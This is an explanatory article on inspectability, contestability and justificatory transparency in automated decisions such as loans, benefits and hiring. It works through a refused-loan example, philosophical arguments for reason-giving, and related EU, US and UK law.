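# Inspectability, contestability and justificatory transparency as design goals for AI decision systems

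## What do inspectability, contestability and justificatory transparency mean?

Inspectability, contestability and justificatory transparency are three properties designers can try to build into AI systems that help decide who gets a loan, a welfare benefit, a job interview or a medical treatment. A system is inspectable if people outside it can examine its inputs, rules, records and workings well enough to check them. A decision is contestable if people can challenge it on stated grounds and a successful challenge changes it. Justificatory transparency is openness about the reasons an organisation relies on to justify a decision or its use of a whole system. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have written about these properties, often under other names. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), for instance, proposes an architecture that keeps moral reasoning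 separate from the pursuit of goals, and lists interpretability, contestability and justifiability as the intended benefits of that separation.

### A refused loan

A woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank runs her application through a computer model, which uses her income, job, debts and credit history to estimate how likely she is to default (fail to repay). The bank refuses everyone whose estimate exceeds a fixed threshold. Hers does, partly because her credit file shows an earlier default. She has never defaulted, but nobody at the bank knows that the entry belongs to another person with the same name, or that her estimate would have been below the threshold without it.

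She is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. If the system were inspectable, she could see the file the bank used, and she would probably find the mistake at once, since she knows which debts are hers. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss a similar applicant, who is refused a mortgage because the bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio. To remedy such errors, they say the bank should ask people to confirm that its record of them is correct and up to date.

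An outside auditor would look for different information. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent evaluation based on evidence, and auditability as the features of a system that make such an evaluation possible. An auditor does not know the woman's debts, but could ask how the bank matches credit records to people, learn that it matches them by name alone, and count how many other files contain a stranger's default. That requires a good deal of access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that outside researchers can often only send inputs to a system and observe the outputs, while a company's own teams may see everything. With only that kind of access, an auditor could submit invented applications and establish that a recorded default hurts an applicant's chances, but could not discover that a real applicant's default was somebody else's.

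Inspectability therefore comes in degrees and can vary between parts of a system. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the program that recommends posts on the social network X, sorts the program's components into four classes. In the first, the published code contains both the logic and the numbers it runs on. In the second, the logic is public but the company sets the numbers elsewhere. The third consists of calls to outside services whose workings nobody can see, and in the fourth the code gives only a component's name. A bank could score well on its own code by this measure and still not reveal the woman's problem, if a credit bureau matched names to records and the bank's code showed only a request for a file.

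Contestability would give her a way to object that the default is not hers, a person or body with a duty to look at her evidence, and a new decision if she is right. A challenge that only gets her own file corrected is local contestation. It becomes global contestation if it also leads the bank to stop matching records by name alone, because that changes the logic for later applicants too. The auditor would gain a record of past challenges and could check whether the bank ever reverses its decisions.

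Justificatory transparency would give the loan applicant the bank's reasons for refusing her. The bank might state that people who have failed to repay before are more likely to do so again, and that it should not lend to people who will probably fail to repay. Those reasons are respectable, but they do not apply to her. Once she knows them, she can argue that the bank's own reasons give it no ground for refusing her. The auditor can also use them as a standard for judging the system.

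### Models, opaque and readable

A trained model is a formula with adjustable numbers that a computer has fitted to past cases. For the loan model, those cases are records of earlier borrowers, including whether each one repaid. The training procedure, not an employee, decides how heavily a default counts. It sets this and all the other weights so that the formula's outputs fit the past cases as closely as possible.

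Some trained models are short enough to read. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, give a toy credit score that subtracts 0.2 times income and 0.3 times credit history, then adds 0.5 times recent defaults. The loan is refused if the total exceeds a threshold. Anyone can see how a default changes that score. A large neural network is opaque because it may contain millions or billions of such numbers, and reading them does not show a person how the network got from the application to the estimate. Interpretability is the extent to which people can follow a model's route from input to output, though writers use the word loosely and some treat it as a synonym for explainability. Interpretability also differs from publication, since a company can keep a readable model secret.

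For an opaque model, engineers can compute a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output produced after the fact. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant with a low income, a stable job and two recent defaults. The explanation starts from the model's average output, 0.4, and divides the rest of the applicant's score among the features: 0.2 for the low income, 0.3 for the defaults and minus 0.1 for the stable job. The total is 0.8, and the bank refuses the loan. A post-hoc explanation may not match what happened inside the model.

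### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Suppose the bank sends the woman a breakdown like that one, and it is accurate: the recorded default did raise her score by the stated amount. She now has an explanation, an account of how the system produced its output, but not a justification, which would be an account of why the decision is right or acceptable under some norm. The breakdown does not show that a default ought to count, or count so heavily, and it is equally accurate whether the default is hers or a stranger's. It also does not show what her score would be without the default, because the 0.3 in the worked example is a share of one particular total, and subtracting it is not the same as running the corrected application through the model again.

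Henin and Le Métayer argued in 2021 that explanations and justifications differ in kind. As Brandes (2026) summarises their position in *Record Sufficiency*, explainability is not enough to make algorithmic decision systems legitimate, and the key requirements are justifiability and contestability. Tajouri and colleagues develop the same distinction, with explanations describing how a decision came about and justifications giving reasons meant to make it acceptable to the people who receive it. Lawyers already had a version of this distinction. Brandes cites the legal scholar Cobbe, who separates an account of how a public body reached a decision from its reasons for reaching it.

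In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) give two examples of what a justification might look like on paper. Both concern a system that the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' employability, and whose deployment stopped in 2020. One sheet presents information on both sides of the question of whether a misclassification could harm a jobseeker. The other lists the ethical principles that the agency gave for the system's development. Kolářová and Schmude recognize that principles are easy to list, and suggest a companion sheet on whether the system meets them in actual use.

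Muralidharan and Savulescu go further and argue that justifiability, which they define as an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct, serves contestability better than openness about the algorithm's inner workings does. The loan case partly supports them. The woman does not need to see the inner workings of a neural network, since a plain statement that the bank refused her because of a default on her record would be enough to alert her to the error. But to prove the error, she would need to inspect the input itself, which is the record with the date, the creditor and whatever else identifies the other person. Because the decision was wrong, an explanation of why it was correct could not replace that record.

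### Justifying the system or justifying the decision

A bank may be able to justify using the model on everyone who applies without being able to justify refusing this one woman. Even if tests showed that the model predicts defaults reliably, performs equally well for men and women, and uses only information the law allows, the refusal would still rest on another person's debt.

Writers disagree about which of these a decision subject is owed. Huang and Grote reserve "justification" for the use of the model as a whole, across everyone it might judge. They divide it into an epistemic part, whether the model is reliable, and a moral part, which includes fairness and legitimacy. Ordinary applicants cannot test reliability themselves, so experts must produce the evidence, and the public is entitled to an assurance that it exists and meets proper standards. On their account, mistakes about individuals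 are handled through contestability. In a note, they acknowledge Dishaw's (2025) opposing view that the justification of an algorithmic decision must convey the reasons for that particular decision.

Others fall between these positions. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2018) holds that an accountable decision-maker must give its decision subjects reasons for the design and operation of its system, and may face sanctions if they find those reasons inadequate. This demand is mostly about the system. Kolářová and Schmude want justifications for both the system and individual decisions. Their "local" justifications help a person judge her own outcome, and their "global" ones help her judge whether the institution should be using such a system at all.

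The disagreement is partly about how to use a word, and Huang and Grote call their own definitions pragmatic. The substantive disagreement is about who must act first. Huang and Grote require the bank to show that its model works in general, and leave the applicant to find the error in her particular case. If Dishaw is right, the bank has not justified the refusal until it has given her the reasons for it. A sentence such as "you defaulted on a car loan two years ago" would have exposed the mix-up on the day the letter arrived. That seems to be an advantage of his view, at least where the error lies in the facts.

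Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) offer a different objection to the demand in *No right to an explanation*. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified individual decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to justify a right. The loan case may not be one of them, since a copy of her credit file would reveal the error without any explanation of the model. A file would help much less if the applicant's data were all correct and the bank had refused her for a bad reason.

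### Contesting a decision and working around it

Banks and software vendors often offer refused applicants recourse, which is advice on what they could change to get a different decision in future. In Huang and Grote's example, a jobseeker learns that one more internship would have got her to the interview. Recourse takes the present decision as correct, so it is no remedy for the woman with the wrong credit file. She might be advised to avoid defaults for the next two years, although she has never defaulted.

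According to Huang and Grote, recourse aims to change a future decision, while contestability aims to change a past one. They add that recourse is cooperative, because the applicant takes the decision to be sound and trusts the advice, whereas contestation is adversarial, because she suspects an error and the bank may prefer that she not find it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that a person who seeks recourse agrees that she would not have repaid the loan and tries to change both that fact and the decision. On their account, a person who contests the decision maintains that she would have repaid and wants the decision corrected to reflect that.

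Information that is useful as advice is rarely useful for a complaint of discrimination. Advice has to concern things a person can change, such as savings or work experience, while a complaint of discrimination concerns things she cannot easily change, such as race, sex or age. Huang and Grote observe that these two sets of features tend not to overlap. A bank that sends only advice therefore leaves out, perhaps unintentionally, the facts that would support the strongest objections.

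A third possibility is an appeal, which corrects a decision that came from faulty or incomplete data. This fits the loan case. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) takes this definition from Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, but treats contestability as broader than recourse and appeal in this sense, because it requires channels through which people can choose to challenge a decision and processes for reviewing it.

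### How far contestability reaches

People who agree that contestability matters still disagree about what it covers. The most modest account concerns what happens after a decision. *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (Almada, 2019) discusses the European data protection law that gives people a right to human intervention. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes Almada's minimum requirement, which is that the design of a contestable system should let users and third parties effectively seek human intervention in a given automated decision. For the woman, this means that a person at the bank will look at her case if she asks.

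Human intervention alone could fall short. A bank employee might open her file, see the default, agree with the model and close the file again. Sarra (2020) argues in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* that the right to contest cannot be reduced to human intervention or to generic opposition to the outcome. Almada also wants more than the minimum. Lyons and colleagues report that Almada wants a representative sample of the people affected to help design the system, so that they detect its risks early and fewer people need to complain later.

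Alfrink and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to the system's whole life. Under their definition, as cited by Huang and Grote, it is meant to protect people against fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate and unjust decisions through an ongoing procedural relationship between decision subjects and the humans in control, in which intervention remains possible. People should be able to dispute choices made during design and development as well as the results. On this account, the name-matching procedure was open to objection before the bank refused anybody. Huang and Grote find the definition too broad for their purposes because it includes much of what they call justification. They prefer to separate the two because the information that would justify a model for a whole population may differ greatly from what one applicant needs to dispute a refusal.

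Freiesleben and colleagues narrow the idea to evidence that should lead a decision-maker to reverse a decision by its own standards. If x is the woman's true features, x̃ the features on file and τ the bank's threshold, the bank refused her because its model's estimate of her probability of default, p̂(x̃), was above τ. But the bank had committed itself to refusing people whose actual probability of default given their true features, p(x), is above τ. The estimate and the actual probability can differ because the model is wrong or because the file is wrong, and in her case the file is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues list three kinds of evidence that can warrant reversal: incorrect data about the person, conflicting predictions from equally well-supported models, and facts about the person that the model left out but that would overrule its prediction. They also rank challenges by strength.

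This account is useful in practice because most disputes about automated decisions never reach a court. The applicant has to persuade the bank, which cannot easily refuse an argument built from its own rules. However, the account sets aside objections to the rules themselves. If an applicant thinks that a five-year-old default should no longer count, or that the threshold is too strict, the decision is not contestable as Freiesleben and colleagues define it, although Alfrink and colleagues would consider her objection.

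Huang and Grote also define contestability by the information a decision subject receives that could support a demand to have the decision withdrawn, but their standard is lower. The evidence must be strong enough to trigger a review, but need not be strong enough to overturn the decision. If the default on file carries a stranger's date of birth, for example, that should trigger a review. To overturn the refusal, the bank would also have to run the corrected application and find the estimate below the threshold. Their definition leaves open whether anything happens after a review is triggered, which is a reason to count a decision as contestable only when a successful challenge changes it.

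Both of these narrow accounts treat the system as the decision-maker. But as Tajouri and colleagues point out, very often a model only produces a recommendation and an employee makes the final decision. An applicant then has two things to challenge, the score and the employee's interpretation of it. Huang and Grote set this harder case aside.

### Having one property without the others

A lender could publish its entire scorecard, with the points for every answer and the total an applicant needs, but accept no complaints. Its system would be about as inspectable as a system can be, but applicants could not contest its decisions. An applicant with somebody else's default on her file could calculate exactly how many points she lost because of the error, but she could not get the lender to correct it.

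A benefits office could have the opposite arrangement. Its staff re-examine every disputed case, reverse many decisions, and send letters that say only "appeal upheld" or "appeal rejected". Claimants get mistakes corrected, but they have to guess what to complain about, and those who lose can't tell whether they made a bad argument or missed a good one.

An employer's model might mark down an applicant for a gap in her employment, while the employer's letter cites a lack of experience because that sounds better. The stated reason played no part in the decision. Kolářová and Schmude are careful to exclude such rationalisations from what they mean by justification. Brandes recounts that American courts review a public agency's action only on the grounds the agency invoked when it acted, and distrust reasons it supplies afterwards. The false reason may leave the applicant worse off than no reason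 would, since she might use her one appeal to prove that she has plenty of experience.

Of the three properties, contestability depends most on the other two. A person cannot contest a rule or an input that nobody recorded, so Brandes calls a sufficient record a precondition for contesting, but adds that a record creates neither a right to contest nor a procedure for it. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020), which would make decisions contestable by stating the norms that govern them as explicit rules, also makes exhaustive record-keeping a cornerstone. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* makes a stronger claim, that lay people cannot meaningfully challenge a decision unless they can understand the algorithm's features and operation. This is too strong as a general rule, because the woman at the bank needs only her file and the fact that defaults count against applicants. Huang and Grote likewise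 do not require the information to concern a model's internal logic. The stronger claim is more plausible for an applicant who suspects that the model is using her postcode as a stand-in for her race.

A person challenging a decision also needs a norm to appeal to. *Let Me Take Over*, a paper on human control of automated systems, argues that showing a contested decision was "correct and permissible" requires looking beyond the system to the decision's wider context. An applicant who complains of a plain factual error can supply the norm even if the bank has not published its reasons. But an applicant who objects that a feature should not count, or counts too much, has no reasons to respond to unless the bank has given them.

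Justificatory transparency is credible only if the decision is also inspectable. The employer's letter about experience looks the same as an honest one, and only someone with access to the record of the decision can tell them apart. Inspectability can exist without the other two, as it does at the lender with the published scorecard, but it requires that records be kept. If a bank overwrites its credit files every month, an auditor with full access in June can't find out why it refused a loan in March, and neither can the bank.

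## Why should the people affected be owed reasons and a way to object?

Records, explanations and appeals cost money and can expose a company's mistakes, so a bank might reasonably ask why it owes a refused applicant anything beyond the refusal. Philosophers and lawyers have offered at least five answers, which start from different premises and don't all apply equally to a private bank.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

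Even if the bank gives the woman its reasons, she may not accept them, as Binns points out in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*. The bank might appeal to the past successes of its machine-learning method, to the scientific rigour of a psychometric test or even to divine providence, and she could doubt any of these. Giving reasons becomes a formality if the bank's standards always prevail, but letting the applicant's standards always prevail would allow one person with unusual views to object to even the most accurate and responsible system.

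Binns's solution is public reason, an ideal that Rawls, Habermas and other political philosophers have defended. It requires people who impose common rules to justify them on grounds that all reasonable members of the society share. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasonable people disagree about religion, about morality and even about what counts as good evidence.
2. If the only justification for a rule is a belief that some people reasonably reject, those people become subject to the will of others.
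3. Every automated decision system rests on disputable assumptions, for example that it is fair to judge one person by the behaviour of others, or that a correlation is good enough without a cause.
4. Therefore, whoever uses such a system must be able to account for it in terms that all reasonable people could accept.

An insurer that charges women less because women tend to drive more responsibly might fail this test. Being a woman does not itself cause responsible driving, and people may reasonably hold that only causes should count. The test also limits what people affected by a decision can complain about. If landlords used to favour a tenant for his religion, he has no grievance when a new scoring system removes that advantage.

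The argument mainly supports justificatory transparency. It also supports contestability, because Binns thinks a decision-maker may have to revise a decision if its justification proves inadequate. It supports inspectability less strongly. Binns suggests that if a bank can say only that a neural network produced the refusal, we may decide that its justification fails by default, but he adds that a system's goals sometimes matter more than how it reaches an output. He applies public reason to companies as well as the state, though he thinks elected governments may rightly face stricter standards.

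Binns deliberately leaves the content of the shared principles open, which limits what the argument can settle. Public reason excludes divine providence as a ground for refusing a loan, but few credit disputes involve grounds of that kind. The bank and the applicant might agree that lending should be fair and prudent but still disagree about whether a default from five years ago should count.

### The authority to govern

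The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to know about governing power and to challenge it if need be, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible. This is the central claim of one of his papers, according to MINT's notice about it, *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, sets out an argument about what Lazar calls "automatic authorities", which are automated systems that largely determine what we may know, what we may have and what our options will be. If such systems govern people, and governing power must be open to public judgement, then those who design and deploy them owe the public an explanation good enough for a reasonable person to determine whether she is governed legitimately.

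This duty is owed to the public at large, so it supports justificatory transparency, enough inspectability to check the stated reasons, and some way for the public to challenge the rules. It offers less to an individual applicant whose credit file is wrong. The duty can apply to private firms, because a company can govern people without being a state, and Abiri counts search engines and social media platforms as examples. The duty is harder to apply to an ordinary bank, because one lender among twenty hardly governs anybody, although a credit bureau that supplies records to all twenty might.

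Abiri also identifies a limit to what appeals can achieve. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body, reviews the company's decisions about users' posts and publishes reasoned opinions. Such procedures can make a platform's use of its power less arbitrary, but they do not justify its having that power. Abiri is concerned with whether people believe the power is rightful. That is a different question from whether it is rightful, since a company could win the public's confidence with misleading reasons.

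### Speaking up for oneself

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model it used to score teachers' performance and help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and dismissed teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had been fired. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses this case to introduce an interest in "informed self-advocacy". The term covers three abilities: to put one's interests to the people who make the rules, to plan one's life so as to satisfy the rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Her argument has four premises:

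1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within institutions that have power over them and that they cannot avoid.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information would.
4. Institutions can provide the explanations at a tolerable cost.

She concludes that people have a right to explanation. To hold decision-makers to account, they need to know the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need to know the rule and have some reliable knowledge of causes, such as what generally enables people to repay loans.

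A bank would probably dispute the third premise, since a copy of a file costs less to provide than an explanation. Vredenburgh tests the premise on the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest mark, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. A single piece of evidence was enough to start this challenge. But most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and Vredenburgh argues that without one they would rarely see that a test score was objectionable unless they knew why the employer thought it relevant to the job.

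That seems right for objections to a rule, but less so for errors of fact such as the stranger's default. Vredenburgh's argument therefore supports justificatory transparency and contestability most strongly, and inspectability mainly as a means to them. It applies to private institutions that distribute goods people can't do without, which plausibly include lenders, but she does not claim that every employer owes every rejected applicant an explanation.

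She also demands less than Binns does. The bank would have to state its rule and give some information about why the rule is appropriate, whereas Binns requires a justification that all reasonable people could accept.

### Reasons as a discipline on officials

Lawyers have long valued reason-giving for its effect on the people who must do it. In 1995, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that a reason is more general than the decision it supports, so an official who gives one commits herself in other cases. If a loan officer writes "refused because of a default in the past six years", she must either refuse the next applicant with such a default or explain the difference. This commitment encourages care, and other people can hold her to it. Vredenburgh cites two related justifications from British law for requiring public bodies to give reasons: the public can better predict later decisions,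 and the person affected can tell whether she has a ground of appeal.

Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* describes officials who changed their stated reasons for a decision. In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups and revoking the visas of those it found. News organisations reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The department first cited a 1952 immigration statute, and later mentioned only a criminal-records check, without specifics. It gave the students no evidence. Officials who can replace one vague reason with another are not bound by either, and the students could not know what to dispute.

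Schauer's argument supports justificatory transparency directly and contestability indirectly, because a stated justification gives people something to appeal against. Schauer developed it for courts and officials, but it applies equally to a bank's loan officers. Binns expects a similar benefit before a system goes into use. People who have to defend the system's goals must first state them, and may then notice a legal problem that the legislature did not foresee.

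Automation makes it harder for the reasons a bank gives to constrain its later decisions. A loan officer can let the reason she gives one applicant guide her next decision, but a sentence in a letter has no effect on a neural network. The bank might tell an applicant that it refused her because of a recent default, then retrain the model and approve others with the same record. To be bound by its reasons, the bank has to check the model's later decisions against them.

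### Publishing the design

Design publicity, a proposal about what organisations should publish, addresses this problem for the system as a whole. It requires them to disclose the system's goals and the moral limits on pursuing them, how they turned those goals into quantities a computer can use, and test results. They must also prove that they apply the same rule to everyone, and announce and justify any change to it. Engineers can in principle supply such a proof even if the rule is too complex to read.

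A stadium that installs face recognition to keep out terrorists shows why the second item matters. The stated goal, "security with little disruption", sounds unobjectionable, but the vendor might have trained the system to make as few mistakes as possible, which treats admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan. Security experts would probably object as soon as they learned this, even without knowing how the network recognises a face.

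The argument for design publicity starts from the fact that even good models sometimes make wrong predictions about people. An organisation can therefore justify each decision only by showing that it came from a justified rule, applied consistently, and not by showing that the decision itself was correct. The public can't judge such a rule without knowing its goals, its measures and its performance, so the organisation must publish them.

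This supports justificatory transparency and part of inspectability. It applies to both private firms and public bodies, even if profit is accepted as a legitimate goal in a market economy. Pamuk reaches a similar conclusion about governments. She argues that to hold anyone responsible for how benefits and burdens fall, citizens need justifications of whole systems, in terms they can understand and by standards set politically.

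Design publicity offers much less to one person who objects to her own result. If she asks the bank for an exception, it can answer that exceptions would be inconsistent. That answer has some force if the bank merely made an unlucky prediction about her, but it has none in the loan case, because the bank used someone else's record and so has not yet applied its rule to her. Even under design publicity, then, the bank needs a procedure for correcting its inputs.

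### Is a good track record enough?

All five arguments assume that people are owed more than good results. One objection is that reliability is what matters, and that developers can establish it without understanding the model. Huang and Grote describe the standard method, which is to test the model on cases that were not in its training data. If there are enough of these cases, and they resemble the ones the model will be used on, its error rate on them is a good estimate of its error rate in practice. Huang and Grote cite Duede (2023) for the conclusion that opacity is therefore epistemically irrelevant, meaning it has no bearing on whether the model's outputs deserve trust.

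As a claim about how to establish reliability, this is hard to dispute when the conditions hold, but often they do not. Huang and Grote note that many models do well in development and then fail in use, because the population has changed or the model relied on a misleading pattern. But they also report that explanations may not be the best remedy, since cleaner data and software that detects unfamiliar cases can be more efficient. These failures are therefore a stronger reason to let outsiders examine the tests and the data than to explain individual decisions.

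A model can also be reliable at predicting the wrong thing. Developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they predict a stand-in. In one well-known case that Huang and Grote mention, the developers of a health-care model used the cost of patients' care to represent their need for it. If less money is spent on some patients than on others who are equally ill, a model could predict costs almost perfectly and still underestimate those patients' needs. Accuracy figures would not reveal the problem, because they would measure how well the model predicts costs. A person has to know what the model predicts in order to object to its use of a stand-in.

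You can't tell from a model's track record which of its decisions are wrong. If a bank's model wrongly refuses 3 in every 100 applicants who would have repaid, it wrongly refuses 3,000 out of 100,000 such applicants. Some of the 3,000 may be able to show that their files are wrong, and the bank's good record with everyone else is no reason to deny them the chance.

The reliability objection therefore succeeds against a general demand to see inside the model, but it doesn't remove the need to state the system's purpose or hear appeals.

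### Do humans meet the same standard?

Loan officers are opaque too, since they cannot list everything that influenced a judgement, and some of the reasons they give may be mistaken. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that demands for transparent algorithms apply a double standard. Walmsley (2020) cites their work in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* and warns that full transparency may be an unrealistically high standard for AI, because humans don't meet it.

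Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, argues that people want justification "to an extent", not full transparency. They demand justification from other people too, and they demand more of it as the stakes rise. Judges must meet strict, codified requirements for justifying their decisions, while nobody expects a friend to justify her choice of restaurant. If the same scale applies to machines, a refused mortgage requires far more justification than a film recommendation.

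Vredenburgh can accept the comparison without giving up her conclusion. Her argument applies to any powerful institution that people can't avoid, including one staffed entirely by humans. On her view, a human bureaucracy that keeps its rules secret wrongs people in much the same way as one that relies on an opaque model. British guidance on workplace discipline already calls for clear rules and for records of the reasons behind any action.

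There may also be grounds for asking more of an automated system than of a human official. Pamuk observes that automation removes chances to deal with an official in person. If child-protection services judge a parent to be a risk, the parent can argue with a caseworker, ask what she meant and correct a misunderstanding. The parent can't do this with a score, so the agency has to create the opportunity deliberately. The double-standard objection still counts against demanding a complete account of a model's calculations, but none of the arguments for giving reasons requires one.

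### Can institutions afford it?

Some critics object, more practically, that the right to explanation demands too much. Huang and Grote count Taylor (*Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, 2024) among those who argue that it would require far more transparency than is now standard in service industries, public policy and even good scientific practice. Karlan and Kugelberg go further and deny that such a right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They reject a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on public reason, and a right to a higher-level explanation.

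Vredenburgh considers a dilemma about cost. Institutions can afford simple, general explanations, but these may be too crude to help anybody, while detailed explanations tailored to each person may help but cost too much. She answers that institutions owe people a high-level description of their rules, with reasons, and that people should have free access to experts who can help them use it.

She supports this with a system that the Australian government used to detect welfare overpayments. The system assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year. Many claimants had seasonal or irregular work, so it credited them with earnings in fortnights when they had earned nothing, and sent them notices of debts they did not owe. A one-sentence description of the method is enough to expose the fault, and takes almost no effort to provide.

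The reply works well for a rule that can be stated in a sentence. For a neural network, Vredenburgh relies on techniques such as fitting a simpler model that imitates the complex one. The simpler model's rules may be only approximately true of the original. Huang and Grote report another of Taylor's objections, that algorithmic explanations can miss the factors that made the difference. It applies here, since an applicant might use her appeal to attack a rule that played no part in her refusal. Explanations that are easy to produce are thus least dependable for the models that people find hardest to understand.

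Her answer would not satisfy Karlan and Kugelberg either, because they also reject a right to higher-level explanations. But even if they are right, the bank may still owe applicants a copy of their files and a correction of any errors. For cases where individual explanations aren't feasible, Abiri suggests other measures that don't require interpreting a neural network: published principles stating what a system is for and what it will not do, short letters in plain language when the consequences are serious, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed.

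### Contesting what nobody can explain

Walmsley goes furthest with the idea that people can object without an explanation. He distinguishes outward transparency, or openness about a system's purpose, abilities and use, from functional transparency, or openness about its inner workings. Outward transparency requires little more than honesty. Functional transparency may be impossible to achieve for machine-learning systems, and it is sometimes undesirable because people could exploit it. If applicants knew that a CV scanner favoured certain universities, they could type "Oxford" or "Cambridge" into their CVs in invisible white text.

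Walmsley tentatively proposes contestability as a substitute where functional transparency is unattainable. He argues that a person can challenge a decision as wrong or unfair without knowing exactly how the system reached it. One of his examples is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit further crimes. Some American courts did not let defendants confront and cross-examine it as they could a human witness, and Walmsley considers that as serious a problem as the program's opacity.

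He suggests three ways to make decisions contestable. A human decision-maker could treat the system's output as one piece of evidence and hear the other side. Developers could collect users' judgements about accuracy and fairness while they build the system. Or the model could treat a successful challenge as an error signal and change its later behaviour, much as a music service adjusts its suggestions when a listener dislikes a song.

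Walmsley recognises that sentencing differs from choosing songs, because a defendant has an interest in claiming that his score is too high. He suggests that the signal could instead record how often parole boards override the system, or whether borrowers repay loans despite predictions that they would not. But the second signal would give the bank no evidence about its mistaken refusals, because an applicant who is refused a loan can never show that she would have repaid it.

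A person who knows nothing about how a decision was made can sometimes still challenge it successfully, if she has independent proof of the right answer. For example, a worker who receives a demand for a debt can dispute it with payslips. A prediction can't be challenged this way, because no document proves that a defendant will not reoffend. Unfairness is also difficult to establish from a single case. Walmsley himself notes that an institution can often defend one discriminatory decision with some plausible argument, whereas bias across thousands of decisions shows up in statistics. Journalists found such a pattern in COMPAS, which labelled Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants who did not. But they needed records of many people's scores and later offences, which no single defendant has.

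The woman at the bank could win her challenge without functional transparency, as Walmsley argues, but she would probably need her credit file. A challenge therefore still requires information, though not necessarily an explanation. Huang and Grote's example is a measure of how uncertain the model was about a particular applicant. It would not explain why the bank refused her, but a reviewer who saw it might look beyond the score.

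## What does the law require of automated decisions?

A refused applicant's legal rights depend on where she lives, what she applied for and how much of the decision a machine made. Statutes rarely name inspectability, contestability or justificatory transparency. They grant narrower rights, such as the right to a copy of one's data, a list of reasons or a review by a human, and each right provides part of one of these properties.

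### Which decisions the law covers

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a specific law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

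The word "solely" left an apparent gap. If a lender bought a score from a credit agency and had an employee sign the refusal, the agency could say it had only calculated a number, and the lender could say a human had decided. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, addressed this arrangement in its *SCHUFA* judgment (C-634/21) of 7 December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation of the score from anyone, because the lender did not have that information and the agency would have no duty to provide it.

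The judgment leaves room for argument about how strongly a lender must rely on a score before Article 22 applies. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If a loan officer regularly departs from the score, Article 22 probably doesn't apply to her decisions.

Other laws apply even if a person plays a real part in the decision. A credit assessment need only "involve" automated processing to fall under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, as Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*. Colorado's new statute covers any output that is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects its outcome. American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit whether a person or a machine decided.

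| Law | Decisions covered | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Applies since 2018 |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Consumer credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | Applies from 20 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Harmful decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk systems | Starting date open to argument |
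| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Fair Credit Reporting Act | Refusals of credit, among others | In force |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Decisions on loans, jobs, housing and similar matters that an automated output materially influences | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with enforcement restricted by a court |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Main provisions in force since February 2026 |

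Britain's 2025 Act replaced its version of Article 22 with a looser rule. Organisations may now generally make solely automated decisions if they tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and offer human intervention. The older, stricter approach still applies mainly to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

### Rules that changed in 2026

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a change to Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the change.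 The Council of the EU, where those states negotiate, was still working on a second compromise text in April 2026. Until the Council and the European Parliament adopt an amendment, the original Article 22 applies.

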